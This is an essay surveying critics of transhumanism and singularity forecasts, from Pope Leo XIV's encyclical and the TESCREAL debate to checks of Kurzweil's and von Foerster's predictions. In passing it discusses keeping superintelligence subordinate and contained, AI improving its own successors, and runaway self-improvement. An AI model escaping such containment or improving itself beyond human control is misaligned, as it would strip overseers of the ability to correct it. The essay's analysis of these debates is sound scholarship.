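Agar's main argument is more modest than Kass's. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argued that some experiences are valuable to humans because of the kind of beings humans are. People watch marathon runners, even though a motorcycle could cover the course in half an hour, because they can imagine the effort of running that far. Radically enhanced beings might find human friendships, sports and music as dull as adults find a toddler's games. A person who became such a being would lose many things they now have good reason to care about.

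An enhanced person would probably be glad to have changed, but Agar thinks this should not persuade anyone to become enhanced. He compares it to the story of the body snatchers, in which aliens replace people with copies that are content to be aliens. The copies' contentment gives the remaining humans no reason to join them.

A transhumanist can answer that growing up also changes what people value, and few adults wish they had stayed six years old. This reply depends on becoming posthuman being like growing up, and the two may differ. Adults usually still love the people they loved as children, and children can see from the adults around them roughly what they will become, whereas no one has yet met a posthuman. Even if Agar is right, he has not shown that posthuman lives would be bad for posthumans. He has given present humans a reason to prefer moderate enhancements, which he accepts and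 defended in an earlier book on parents' choices.

### Pope Leo's encyclical

The Catholic Church made its own case in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on what it means to safeguard humanity in an age of AI (Leo XIV, 2026). The pope writes that a culture that measures value by efficiency tempts people to see themselves as projects to optimise. He argues that treating any single good as absolute does harm, as when one species spreads at the expense of an ecosystem, and that intelligence pursued in this way crowds out affection and commitment. He would judge a civilisation by how well it cares for people, such as by reading to a child or keeping an old person company.

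Leo likens transhumanism and posthumanism to an "archipelago" of different schools of thought, connected by a shared faith in technology and a wish to transcend human limits. He objects to this vision, not to technology itself. He warns that if people see the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they will more easily accept that some lives are worth less. They may then justify "necessary sacrifices" that fall on the most vulnerable.

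The history of eugenics supports this warning, and the warning also fits successionists who would accept human extinction. It fits most transhumanists less well, because they reject compulsion. In addition, doctors have tried to improve people's bodies for centuries without generally despising their patients.

Leo then writes in the encyclical that people mature through limits such as illness, old age and failure, which make room for compassion and generosity. He argues that ending all suffering would also end love, since anyone who loves can be hurt, and that knowing their own weakness helps people recognise one another's dignity. He cites the founding of the Red Cross and the abolition of slavery as evidence that flawed people can make history more humane, through long effort and many setbacks. He concludes that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", but that people can welcome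 technology that relieves suffering, provided they keep their capacity for relationship and love.

Finally, Leo says that people can become authentically "more than human" only through God's gift of grace. Christians have long believed that God calls people to go beyond their own nature. Leo follows Thomas Aquinas in teaching that no created being can do this by its own power, because the distance between a finite nature and God is infinite. On this view, living for 1,400 years instead of 80 would bring a person no closer to fulfilment.

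People who do not believe in God have no reason to accept the last step, but they can still consider what Leo says about limits. Comment's *which future do we want*, a statement of Christian humanism, similarly holds that human limits "are not defects". Transhumanists reply that accepting some limits does not mean accepting Alzheimer's disease, which destroys the memories on which relationships depend. Leo should agree, since curing it would protect the capacities he wants to keep. Illness gives people a chance to be compassionate, but this does not justify preserving it, just as the courage of firefighters does not justify allowing fires.

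Most transhumanists do not promise an end to all suffering. People with very long and healthy lives would still suffer rejection, accidents and grief. Leo's warning applies more directly to David Pearce, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology.

*On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian Transhumanist response from 2026, accepts much of the encyclical, including that AI development is becoming reckless and that some transhumanist ideas conflict with Church teaching. But it argues that Christian humanism, which it traces to the Renaissance, may not have the intellectual tools for a digital age, and that Christian transhumanists can combine the best of both traditions. They too want to become "more than human", by fulfilling their humanity in faith, hope and love. A reader asked whether "more fully human" would be better, since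 "more than human" might suggest that what God created was not enough.

The response does not name an enhancement that Christian transhumanists would allow and Leo would forbid, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree in practice. Leo writes that innovation can be a way to take part in God's act of creation. A Christian transhumanist could argue that God might work through a drug against ageing as well as through prayer. Leo could accept the drug, but not the idea that it brings salvation.

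Leo also doubts that alignment is enough to make AI safe for humanity. In the encyclical, he argues that if a few people decide what counts as moral, whoever controls AI will impose their own values on everyone. He wants open debate about those values, and politics strong enough to slow development. Yudkowsky shared this fear, but he hoped that a superintelligence could work out what humanity would want. Leo thinks people have to take part in deciding those values themselves.

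### Humanists who accept powerful AI

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, defends humanity without appealing to God or a fixed human nature. In a 2026 Vox interview, *How to fall in love with humanity again*, she traces the appeal of transhumanism to loneliness, exhaustion and failing institutions. She thinks people who have lost faith in one another come to see contempt for humanity as enlightened.

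In *What’s driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), which reproduces more of the conversation, she rejects the idea of a "blueprint" for human beings. People have always remade themselves with language, tools and culture. She takes the word "autofabrication", or self-making, from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. She thinks humans may be unique in having to decide each day how to live. She would be happy to share the planet with many more kinds of minds, but she resents companies that sell language models disguised as minds. She also wants people to repair the systems that keep them alive before dreaming of utopia.

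Because Vallor treats remaking ourselves as part of being human, she doesn't have to say which parts of human nature are sacred, but she also has no obvious limit on how much we should change. A transhumanist can say that implants are simply the next step. Vallor's disagreement with transhumanists is therefore mostly about priorities. She says that people whose basic needs are met will find their own ways to transcend their limits.

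Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman", arguing that solving problems faster than a person does not make a machine more than human if it cannot feel joy, love or pain. AI systems have since overtaken people at much intellectual work, but this does not refute her, because she was not measuring humanity by such work. It does weaken any reassurance her argument might offer, since a machine without feelings could still take people's jobs or power.

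Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to build superintelligence and keep humans in charge of it. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he proposes "subordinate" and "controllable" systems with limits on their autonomy. Most would specialise in a field such as medicine or clean energy. His example is a Microsoft system that diagnosed 85% of a set of very hard published cases, while doctors diagnosed at most about 20%. He thinks specialised systems would be easier to contain than one that could do everything and keep improving itself. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

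Suleyman admits that nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee that a superintelligence is safe, and that less careful developers might move faster. In September 2026 he called on the leading companies to coordinate on safety. Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief* that this would include disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties. Two months later Suleyman called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, although Abhijith M B (2026) notes in *Really, really nervous* that Microsoft was still racing to build the most advanced AI. His plan depends on competitors accepting similar limits, because customers may otherwise buy the more autonomous systems.

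Suleyman also wrote that "humans matter more than AI". *towards humanist superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, welcomes his essay but warns that he might use this principle to dismiss all concern for digital minds. Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that Suleyman has since said he would consider giving rights to AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious. If they were, keeping them permanently subordinate would be hard to defend.

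Suleyman, Vallor and Leo would probably disagree about one of Suleyman's main products, a cheap AI companion for everyone who wants one. He says companions should support human relationships, not replace them. Leo fears that simulated affection could make people lose the desire for real relationships, and Vallor objects to any machine that pretends to be a mind.

### Therapy, enhancement and bans

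Nearly all these critics accept therapy, which restores health, and are more suspicious of enhancement, which goes beyond it. The distinction is useful but not sharp. A vaccine gives healthy children an immunity they were not born with, yet hardly any bioconservatives object. Ageing is a harder case because it happens to everyone, so slowing it looks like enhancement, but it is also the main risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. A drug that delayed both by ten years would be a therapy for dementia and a step towards the longer lives that transhumanists want. Such a drug seems to pass Leo's test, since people would keep their capacity for love. Kass would have more doubts, because he thinks that knowing life is short helps people take it seriously.

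The critics also disagree about what the law should forbid. Kass chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, and Fukuyama and Sandel were members. In 2002 all 17 members who took a position wanted to ban cloning to produce children, but they split over cloning embryos for medical research. Ten, including Kass and Fukuyama, wanted a four-year moratorium, while Sandel and six others wanted to allow the research under regulation. Fukuyama also wanted a new regulator that could permit therapy and restrict enhancement.

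In a 2002 article that Bostrom quotes, George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi proposed treating human cloning and all inheritable genetic changes as "crimes against humanity", arguing that posthumans and ordinary humans might try to exterminate each other. Their proposal would forbid even the inheritable changes to prevent grave disease that Habermas was willing to allow. Bostrom would ban biological weapons but not medical uses of genetics, and would let governments restrict enhancement only when someone uses it to harm others.

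In the *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy called for giving up some research, not just banning particular uses. He argued that nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, whereas a small group might one day build a self-copying germ or machine with little more than knowledge. He proposed inspections and an oath for scientists like the one doctors take. He argued mainly from the risk of disaster, but he also doubted that people who moved their minds into machines would still be themselves, or even human.

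Joy's model was the renunciation of biological weapons, by the United States in 1969 and by international treaty in 1972. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Kurzweil accepted that people should give up some narrow and especially dangerous lines of work, but he thought a broad ban would require a totalitarian state and drive research underground. Biological weapons were also relatively easy to renounce because few people had any use for them, whereas superintelligence, which campaigners want to prohibit at least for a time, might cure people's diseases.

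## The charge that the singularity is a religion or an ideology

Bioconservatives dispute whether a posthuman future would be good. Other critics ask why anyone believes in such a future, and who gains from the belief. Some think the singularity is a new form of the Christian apocalypse, and others think it is an ideology that helps AI companies gain power.

Many critics make both charges at once. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* attributes a "new-age religion" to powerful figures in Silicon Valley. In remarks published by the National Catholic Reporter, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), compared the believers to people who join cults, and added: "They just have billions of dollars to actually enact their ideas." But the two charges need different evidence, because a religion can be powerless and a nonreligious idea can make its promoters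 powerful.

### The resemblance to apocalyptic religion

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western inventors had been seeking salvation through technology for about a thousand years. Early Christians mostly associated practical crafts with humanity's fallen state. From the ninth century, Noble wrote, some Christian thinkers taught that these crafts were a remnant of Adam's original perfection, and that practising them could help restore it. He traced this hope through Francis Bacon to the twentieth-century builders of nuclear weapons, rockets and AI. He thought that people who use technology to pursue transcendence neglect the ordinary needs it could meet.

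Noble showed that many inventors had religious motives, but he mostly picked inventors who talked about them. Nearly everyone in Bacon's England was a Christian, so we would expect its inventors to be Christians too. To show that religion drove their work, he would have had to compare them with less devout inventors.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower claim in a 2008 article and a 2010 book, both called *Apocalyptic AI*. He compared popular books by Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, and found the same features in both:

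| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| A dualist world | Good struggles with evil in a corrupt world | Minds and machines are held back by slow, mortal bodies |
| A coming break | God soon ends the present age | Machines soon overtake humans |
| Purified bodies | The saved receive bodies that cannot decay | People upload their minds to machines |
| A new realm | The saved live in a heavenly kingdom | Uploaded minds live in virtual worlds and spread through the universe |

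The third row is perhaps the most striking. The apostle Paul wrote that "flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God", and Moravec thought flesh and blood could not keep up with robots. Geraci also argued that such promises helped researchers win prestige and funding, which is a milder version of the charge about power.

The comparison with religion fits some forecasts much better than others. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion includes a break in history but no dualism, new bodies or heaven. Vernor Vinge expected a break that might well end in extinction. Even Kurzweil's forecast has no Last Judgement, since he predicts immortality for everyone who lives long enough, regardless of how they have behaved.

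Oliver Krüger, another scholar of religion, explains part of this difference by separating transhumanists from "technological posthumanists". He places Max More among the transhumanists, many of whom are openly hostile to religion. The technological posthumanists, such as Moravec, Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and Frank Tipler, expected machines to replace humanity as the agent of evolution.

Krüger finds the clearest religious inheritance among the posthumanists. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought evolution had passed from matter to life to mind, and that all life would finally converge on God at an "Omega Point". Tipler borrowed the term and identified this point with the end of the universe. Kurzweil divides the history of evolution into six stages. The first three and the last resemble Teilhard's, although Kurzweil does not say where he got them. By contrast, More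 has complained that people mix technological utopias with the Christian apocalypse. Geraci's charge is therefore much stronger against Kurzweil than against transhumanists in general.

In *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, published in TIME, the religion writer Bucar (2026) argues that technology leaders' eschatology is shaping how they develop AI behind closed doors. An eschatology is a set of beliefs about where the world is heading and what that requires of people now, and Bucar says nobody has to be religious to have one. Her examples are Zohran Mamdani, who thinks people can build a better future with free childcare and buses, and Stephen Miller, who thinks they can recover a lost one through mass deportations. By this definition almost everyone in politics has an eschatology, so merely having one can't be what is wrong with AI executives. Her concern about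 closed doors is more specific, because voters can't reject an executive's vision as they can Mamdani's.

People in the AI industry have noticed the resemblance too. Christianity Today quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as suspecting that much enthusiasm for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is "misplaced religious impulses from people brought up in a secular culture". In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026) reports that AI researchers joke at parties about "building God", but nobody she has met means it literally. Balwit is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, so she knows these researchers well but also has a reason to present them favorably.

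Epstein, in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, finds digital deities, moral codes and threats of damnation. The best-known threat dates from 2010, when a LessWrong user suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but did not help build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted the post. Some readers were frightened, but the idea never became a common belief on the site, so it is poor evidence of what most members thought.

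### Whether a religious forecast can be true

James Hughes compared singularitarians to religious millennialists but accepted that their forecasts might still come true. Noble's examples show that people with religious hopes for technology can build machines that work. Wernher von Braun, who designed the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, was a devout Christian, and the crew of Apollo 8 read from Genesis while orbiting the Moon. If Noble is right, religious hopes were misleading about what such machines would do for people's souls, but they did not stop engineers from building them.

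Religious motives can still make a person's testimony less valuable. Suppose that Kurzweil longs for immortality so much that he would predict a singularity whether or not one was coming. Then

*P*(he predicts it | it is coming) = *P*(he predicts it | it is not coming),

and his prediction is no evidence either way. Someone who had put the chance of a singularity at 10% before reading him should still put it at 10%, not at zero. Good's argument also remains to be answered, because its premises do not depend on anyone's wishes.

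An older dispute concerns whether the belief in progress is really Christian. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that modern people had turned the hope of salvation into a belief in progress. Hans Blumenberg replied that the two ideas differ in kind, since God ends history from outside while people make progress through their own work. The singularity has elements of both, because people would build the first superintelligent machine and then lose control of what followed. Plans to make superintelligence safe are closer to Blumenberg's idea of progress, since they depend on people's continued work.

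The critics' own arguments may also have religious roots. The forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* argues that attacks on the movement's millenarianism echo twentieth-century theological disputes about determinism and the coming kingdom of God. Even if this is true, it doesn't refute the critics, just as Teilhard's influence doesn't refute Kurzweil.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski openly judged the idea by the company it kept. In October 2016 he gave a talk in Zagreb, which he published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He set out six premises for the fear of a runaway AI:

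1. Thinking minds exist.
2. Brains are ordinary matter.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, including ones far more intelligent than people.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. It would want to improve itself.

Cegłowski disputed parts of this argument, but he also offered what he called an outside argument. He imagined people in robes and beads coming to your door with a case for joining them that you cannot refute. He thought you should still turn them away, because you can recognize them as a cult from what you know about such groups. He saw similar warning signs in the grandiose plans of people who feared superintelligence.

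This is a sensible way to treat strangers when checking their claims would be hard. But Cegłowski had opened his talk with a case where people did check. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos used calculations to settle whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. He pointed out that they understood nuclear reactions well, which nobody could say of machine intelligence. When no such calculation is possible, it is reasonable to give some weight to who is making the claim, but that weight should shrink as evidence about the machines accumulates.

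In 2016 Cegłowski said that AI was succeeding because engineers fed huge amounts of data to fairly simple neural networks, and he was right. He inferred that AI was not heading towards self-improvement, because the only way to improve a trained network was to retrain it on more data. Engineers have since used much the same method to build general-purpose systems, which now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors. Retraining is still necessary, but AI systems help with it. His remarks about robes and beads were not evidence about neural networks, and the technical part of his case looks much weaker now, though none of this proves that a runaway will follow.

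### The TESCREAL bundle

In an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres blamed companies' efforts to build AGI on seven overlapping ideologies, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists want people to merge with technology and spread through space. Rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. Longtermists treat what the philosopher William MacAskill calls "positively influencing the long-term future" as a key moral priority (quoted in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026).

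In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls being alarmed by Kurzweil's ideas at first, then accepting them because technology seemed unstoppable, and eventually working as a research assistant on *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper's first main claim, that transhumanism grew out of eugenics. Gebru and Torres describe two waves of eugenics. Julian Huxley belonged to the first. Supporters of the second, which began in the late twentieth century, looked to genetic engineering and other new technologies, and usually left the choice to individuals. Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as part of the second wave and trace it to Huxley and other first-wave eugenicists. They argue that the old racism, classism, ableism and sexism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and lead it to make systems that harm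 marginalised groups.

Huxley's role in the eugenics movement is well documented, and there is later evidence of racism among transhumanists. In 1996 Nick Bostrom wrote to the extropians' mailing list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email. But his email does not show what people at AI companies think today.

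An idea's ancestry is weak evidence too. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and nobody rejects a regression because of that. Gebru and Torres could reply that statistics has no built-in goal, whereas transhumanists still want to improve human beings. Many transhumanists support choosing embryos for intelligence, which some philosophers call liberal eugenics. Whether that deserves the horror people feel at forced sterilisation depends on whether they are horrified by the coercion or by ranking people by their genes. Someone who objects to the ranking can argue against embryo selection without appealing to the history of eugenics.

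In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) extends the word "eugenics" further, to people who want to upload themselves and people who want autonomous AIs to replace humanity. Torres writes that eugenicists wanted some groups within the human species to dominate, while these people want a new species to do so. The comparison captures a shared belief that some beings are superior and should inherit the Earth, but it stretches "eugenics" to cover plans that do not involve heredity.

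The second claim, about shared people and money, is the best supported. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* lists the people and organisations associated with each of the seven ideologies. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could reasonably appear under most of them, and donors such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn funded some of the institutions.

The third claim is that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents the paper as explaining how AGI became a dominant goal in the field. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks instead. An engineer can test whether a system translates Swahili accurately, but cannot test a machine that is supposed to do everything, because there is no list of what it should and should not do. The merit of this advice does not depend on their history of Huxley and eugenics.

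### Whether the bundle holds together

People labeled "TESCREALists" disagree about nearly everything that matters in AI policy, including how fast to build superintelligence and whether machines may replace humanity. A politician could not predict from the label alone how one of them would vote on a superintelligence ban.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the acronym can still be useful. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen are opponents, but both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would puzzle a medieval peasant until someone explained that both sides believe in elections. Torres (2023) notes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen called himself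 a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while.

Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as if everyone in it held them. An effective altruist can worry about AI because of the arguments about AI, without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Brennan also thinks much of the disagreement is about facts. If AI might kill everyone within 30 years, concern for people now alive is a good enough reason to make AI risk a priority, without longtermist philosophy.

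The neuroscientist Eli Sennesh and the technoprogressive James Hughes replied to Gebru and Torres in a 2023 essay, before the paper came out. They shared some of the criticisms, especially of Silicon Valley's elites. But they thought talk of a toxic bundle promoted by a cabal of rich men had the form of a conspiracy theory, and that it led people on the left to give up on the future instead of proposing a better one. They were still making this case in July 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

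Calling Gebru and Torres's argument a "conspiracy theory" is partly unfair. They mostly cite published books, known donations and public organisations, and people can share friends and funders without a secret plan. Sennesh and Hughes have a stronger case when they object to lumping people together. Hughes has spent decades arguing for public medicine and a basic income, and a label that groups him with Andreessen hides most of what either man wants. Hughes also has a personal interest in saving futurism's reputation.

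Torres has answered the sceptics several times in 2026. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes TESCREAL as a name that refers to "the dominant, orthodox worldview within Silicon Valley" and indicates where that worldview came from. On this account, people can disagree about safety or succession and still share the aim of a posthuman civilisation spread across the universe. Torres therefore treats the dispute over succession and merging as a disagreement within the movement.

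This answer makes the label easier to defend but less informative. If "TESCREAL" means whatever most powerful people in Silicon Valley believe, the worldview dominates Silicon Valley by definition, and the label cannot explain how it came to do so. If it means a specific hope for a posthuman universe, it might explain a great deal, but Torres then has to show that particular executives have that hope. In its summary of the paper, Globaia sensibly cautions that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

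Pérez-Urbina examined 14 texts that AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, labelling sentences that showed excessive faith in technology and sentences that challenged it. He found that the executives' views varied widely and became more polarised after ChatGPT launched in 2022. But executives often acknowledged a risk and then proposed more technology as the solution. The sample is small and covers only published prose, so it can show that executives present themselves differently from one another, but not what they believe in private.

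### Warnings as a source of power

People who sincerely believe in superintelligence may still gain power by talking about it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) argues that executives who warn of a catastrophe while racing to build the technology that would cause it cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians". The role suits them, in his view, because it requires enormous investment, light regulation and a few people making the decisions. He writes that the public hears less, meanwhile, about warehouse workers whose movements are controlled by an algorithm. He sees the effect in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which imposed its strictest duties on developers of very large models, and in Britain's decision to set up a taskforce on extreme risks.

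Those examples only partly support O'Sullivan. Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, made large companies share technical information with the government. That is an odd result if the warnings were meant to keep regulation light. Strict rules can protect large companies from small rivals that cannot afford to comply, but O'Sullivan would need to show that this happened.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Officials might still neglect one set of risks for the other, because governments have limited time and money.

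In *Red Lines*, Wallens (2026) goes further and argues that warnings of a rogue AI conceal the industrialists' reactionary aims. But many who give these warnings do not stand to gain from them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The treaty that Yudkowsky wants would destroy the AI companies' most valuable business. A warning may be true even when the speaker profits from it.

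O'Sullivan's argument is more convincing when applied to the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. Hughes and Dale Carrico had already complained that this belief discourages people from acting politically. It also gives companies an excuse, because someone who thinks a dangerous machine is coming anyway can present building it as a public service. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Sam Altman sent him in May 2015, before the company existed. Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. The belief in inevitability thus helped justify founding a company that then sped up the race.

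### What started the race

Torres makes a much larger causal claim in *The Media Is Failing Us*, that every major company racing to build superintelligence came directly out of the TESCREAL movement. Torres also claims that the founders were originally motivated by a utopian vision and that profit became important only after ChatGPT. Some links are well documented, such as Thiel's support for both the Singularity Institute and DeepMind. The *New York Times* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei was enthusing to a friend about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in 2007, years before he worked in AI.

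"Every" is an exaggeration. Meta set up its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has long mocked fears of superintelligence, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Torres could answer that these companies joined a race that DeepMind and OpenAI had started. OpenAI began as a non-profit, which supports the view that its founders were not mainly after money. But Altman's email is about keeping AI out of Google's sole control and does not mention a posthuman paradise.

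Torres also makes executives' claims sound less cautious than they are. In November, Torres said that Amodei expects superintelligence to let people upload their minds within three to eight years. But in the passage Torres had quoted a month earlier, Amodei wrote only that uploads "might someday" help humanity transcend its physical limits, and added that they carry risks.

Scientific ambition is a rival explanation for the race to build AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) makes an argument against that goal close to Gebru and Torres's, but it traces the pursuit of human-level intelligence to the 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and others for the workshop that gave the field its name. Better chips and larger data sets made that ambition practical in the 2010s. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017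 while working on translation. The movement may have persuaded a few people to start early without causing the race.

Historians could test this with DeepMind's first pitches to investors, OpenAI's early board papers and the emails between their founders, which would show the reasons people gave before they had a public image to protect. Funding records would show how much of the first money came from donors with ties to the movement, and whether other investors had been willing to pay. Historians could also interview those involved, particularly people who turned these companies down, but founders who now run famous companies may remember their motives as nobler than they were. Another test would be a comparison with Meta and DeepSeek. If companies without such ties had pursued AGI just as early and as hard, ideology would explain little.

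The claim that eugenic attitudes produce harmful AI would need a different test. In 2018 Gebru and Joy Buolamwini found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender misidentified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Nobody had built those programs as a step towards AGI, and unrepresentative training data could account for much of the gap. To show that the ideology is responsible, researchers would have to find that companies with close ties to the movement make more discriminatory systems than other companies, or trace a design decision to someone's belief that some people matter less.

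## Whether the forecasts have held

People's motives for predicting a singularity don't settle whether one is coming, but some forecasters gave dates, and a few of those have passed. Checking these forecasts takes a little mathematics, because people who all speak of accelerating progress can expect very different things.

### Which kinds of growth reach infinity

Let *I* be the level of technology, or the intelligence of the best machines. The earlier equation for the growth of knowledge then becomes

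d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*a*,

and again growth is exponential if the exponent *a* is 1 and reaches infinity at a definite time if it is higher. Suppose that *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 a year, so that growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of *a*. If *a* is 1, the solution is *I* = e^(0.1*t*). If *a* is 2, it is *I* = 1/(1 − 0.1*t*).

| *a* | *I* after nine years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
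| 0.5 | 2.1 | *I* keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year |
| 1 | 2.5 | *I* doubles about every seven years for ever |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | *I* becomes infinite in year 100 |
| 2 | 10 | *I* becomes infinite in year 10 |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so a model with *a* above 1 must fail before its singular date. The rows for 1 and 1.1 are hard to tell apart in practice, because after nine years they differ by about 4%, which is less than the error in most measures of technology. Yet only 1.1 leads to a singularity. Growth towards a ceiling is just as hard to detect early. If *a* is 1 but *I* can never exceed 1,000, then after nine years *I* is less than 1% below its value without a ceiling.

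### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes the best-known argument from past growth and applies it to both evolution and technology. Each stage of progress produces better methods for creating the next stage. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a flat chip, improves along an S-shaped curve and eventually reaches its limit. Kurzweil thought a new method would then take over, so the overall trend would stay exponential. He counted five such methods in computing, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits.

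Kurzweil's simplest model assumes that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is the case *a* = 1. Kurzweil then added exponentially growing spending on computers, which makes the growth rate itself rise. This "double" exponential is faster but still finite at every date, and he acknowledged that growth rates "remain finite".

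Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has no singular point, so he had to choose a date. In his 2005 book, he picked 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. A threshold of a million times would have given an earlier date.

He also claimed that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. If the rate doubles every decade, and each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is

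10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Counting each decade at its starting rate gives half as much progress, and letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800 years' worth. Kurzweil was inconsistent. In *Reinventing humanity*, he expected the first 20 years' worth of progress to take 14 calendar years, but by the sum above it would take ten.

A bigger difficulty is that "years of progress" has no agreed measure. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that a century of progress at the 2001 rate would take only 25 years, so it should be complete by now. American life expectancy rose by about 1.4 years during the 1990s, and a century at that pace would have added 14 years. Between 2000 and 2024 it rose by about two years. The forecast looks far better if progress is measured by the price of computing, but many transhumanists wanted longer lives at least as much as faster computers.

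Kurzweil's forecasts for hardware are easier to check. He estimated that a brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He expected supercomputers to reach this speed by 2010, and they did in 2012. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2023. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2023 did about 5 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, which is some 400 times too slow. With the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use, it was still a few dozen times too slow. Both forecasts were too early, the one for $1,000 computers by much more.

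### The day the population became infinite

Forecasts of runaway progress are older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that the American historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled and extended the trend to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by the end of the twentieth century. Both were wrong, but neither had fitted an equation closely enough to show where the forecast failed.

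The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did. They pointed out that most animals compete for limited food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they become crowded. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They obtained

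*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This is the earlier equation with *a* very close to 2. It matched the historical estimates to within about 7% on average, and it made the population infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
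| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The world population was about 8.3 billion on November 13, 2026, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday and the calculated date had a margin of five and a half years either way. His population curve was a more serious proposal. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the curve gave fairly accurate projections from the 1960s to the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993.

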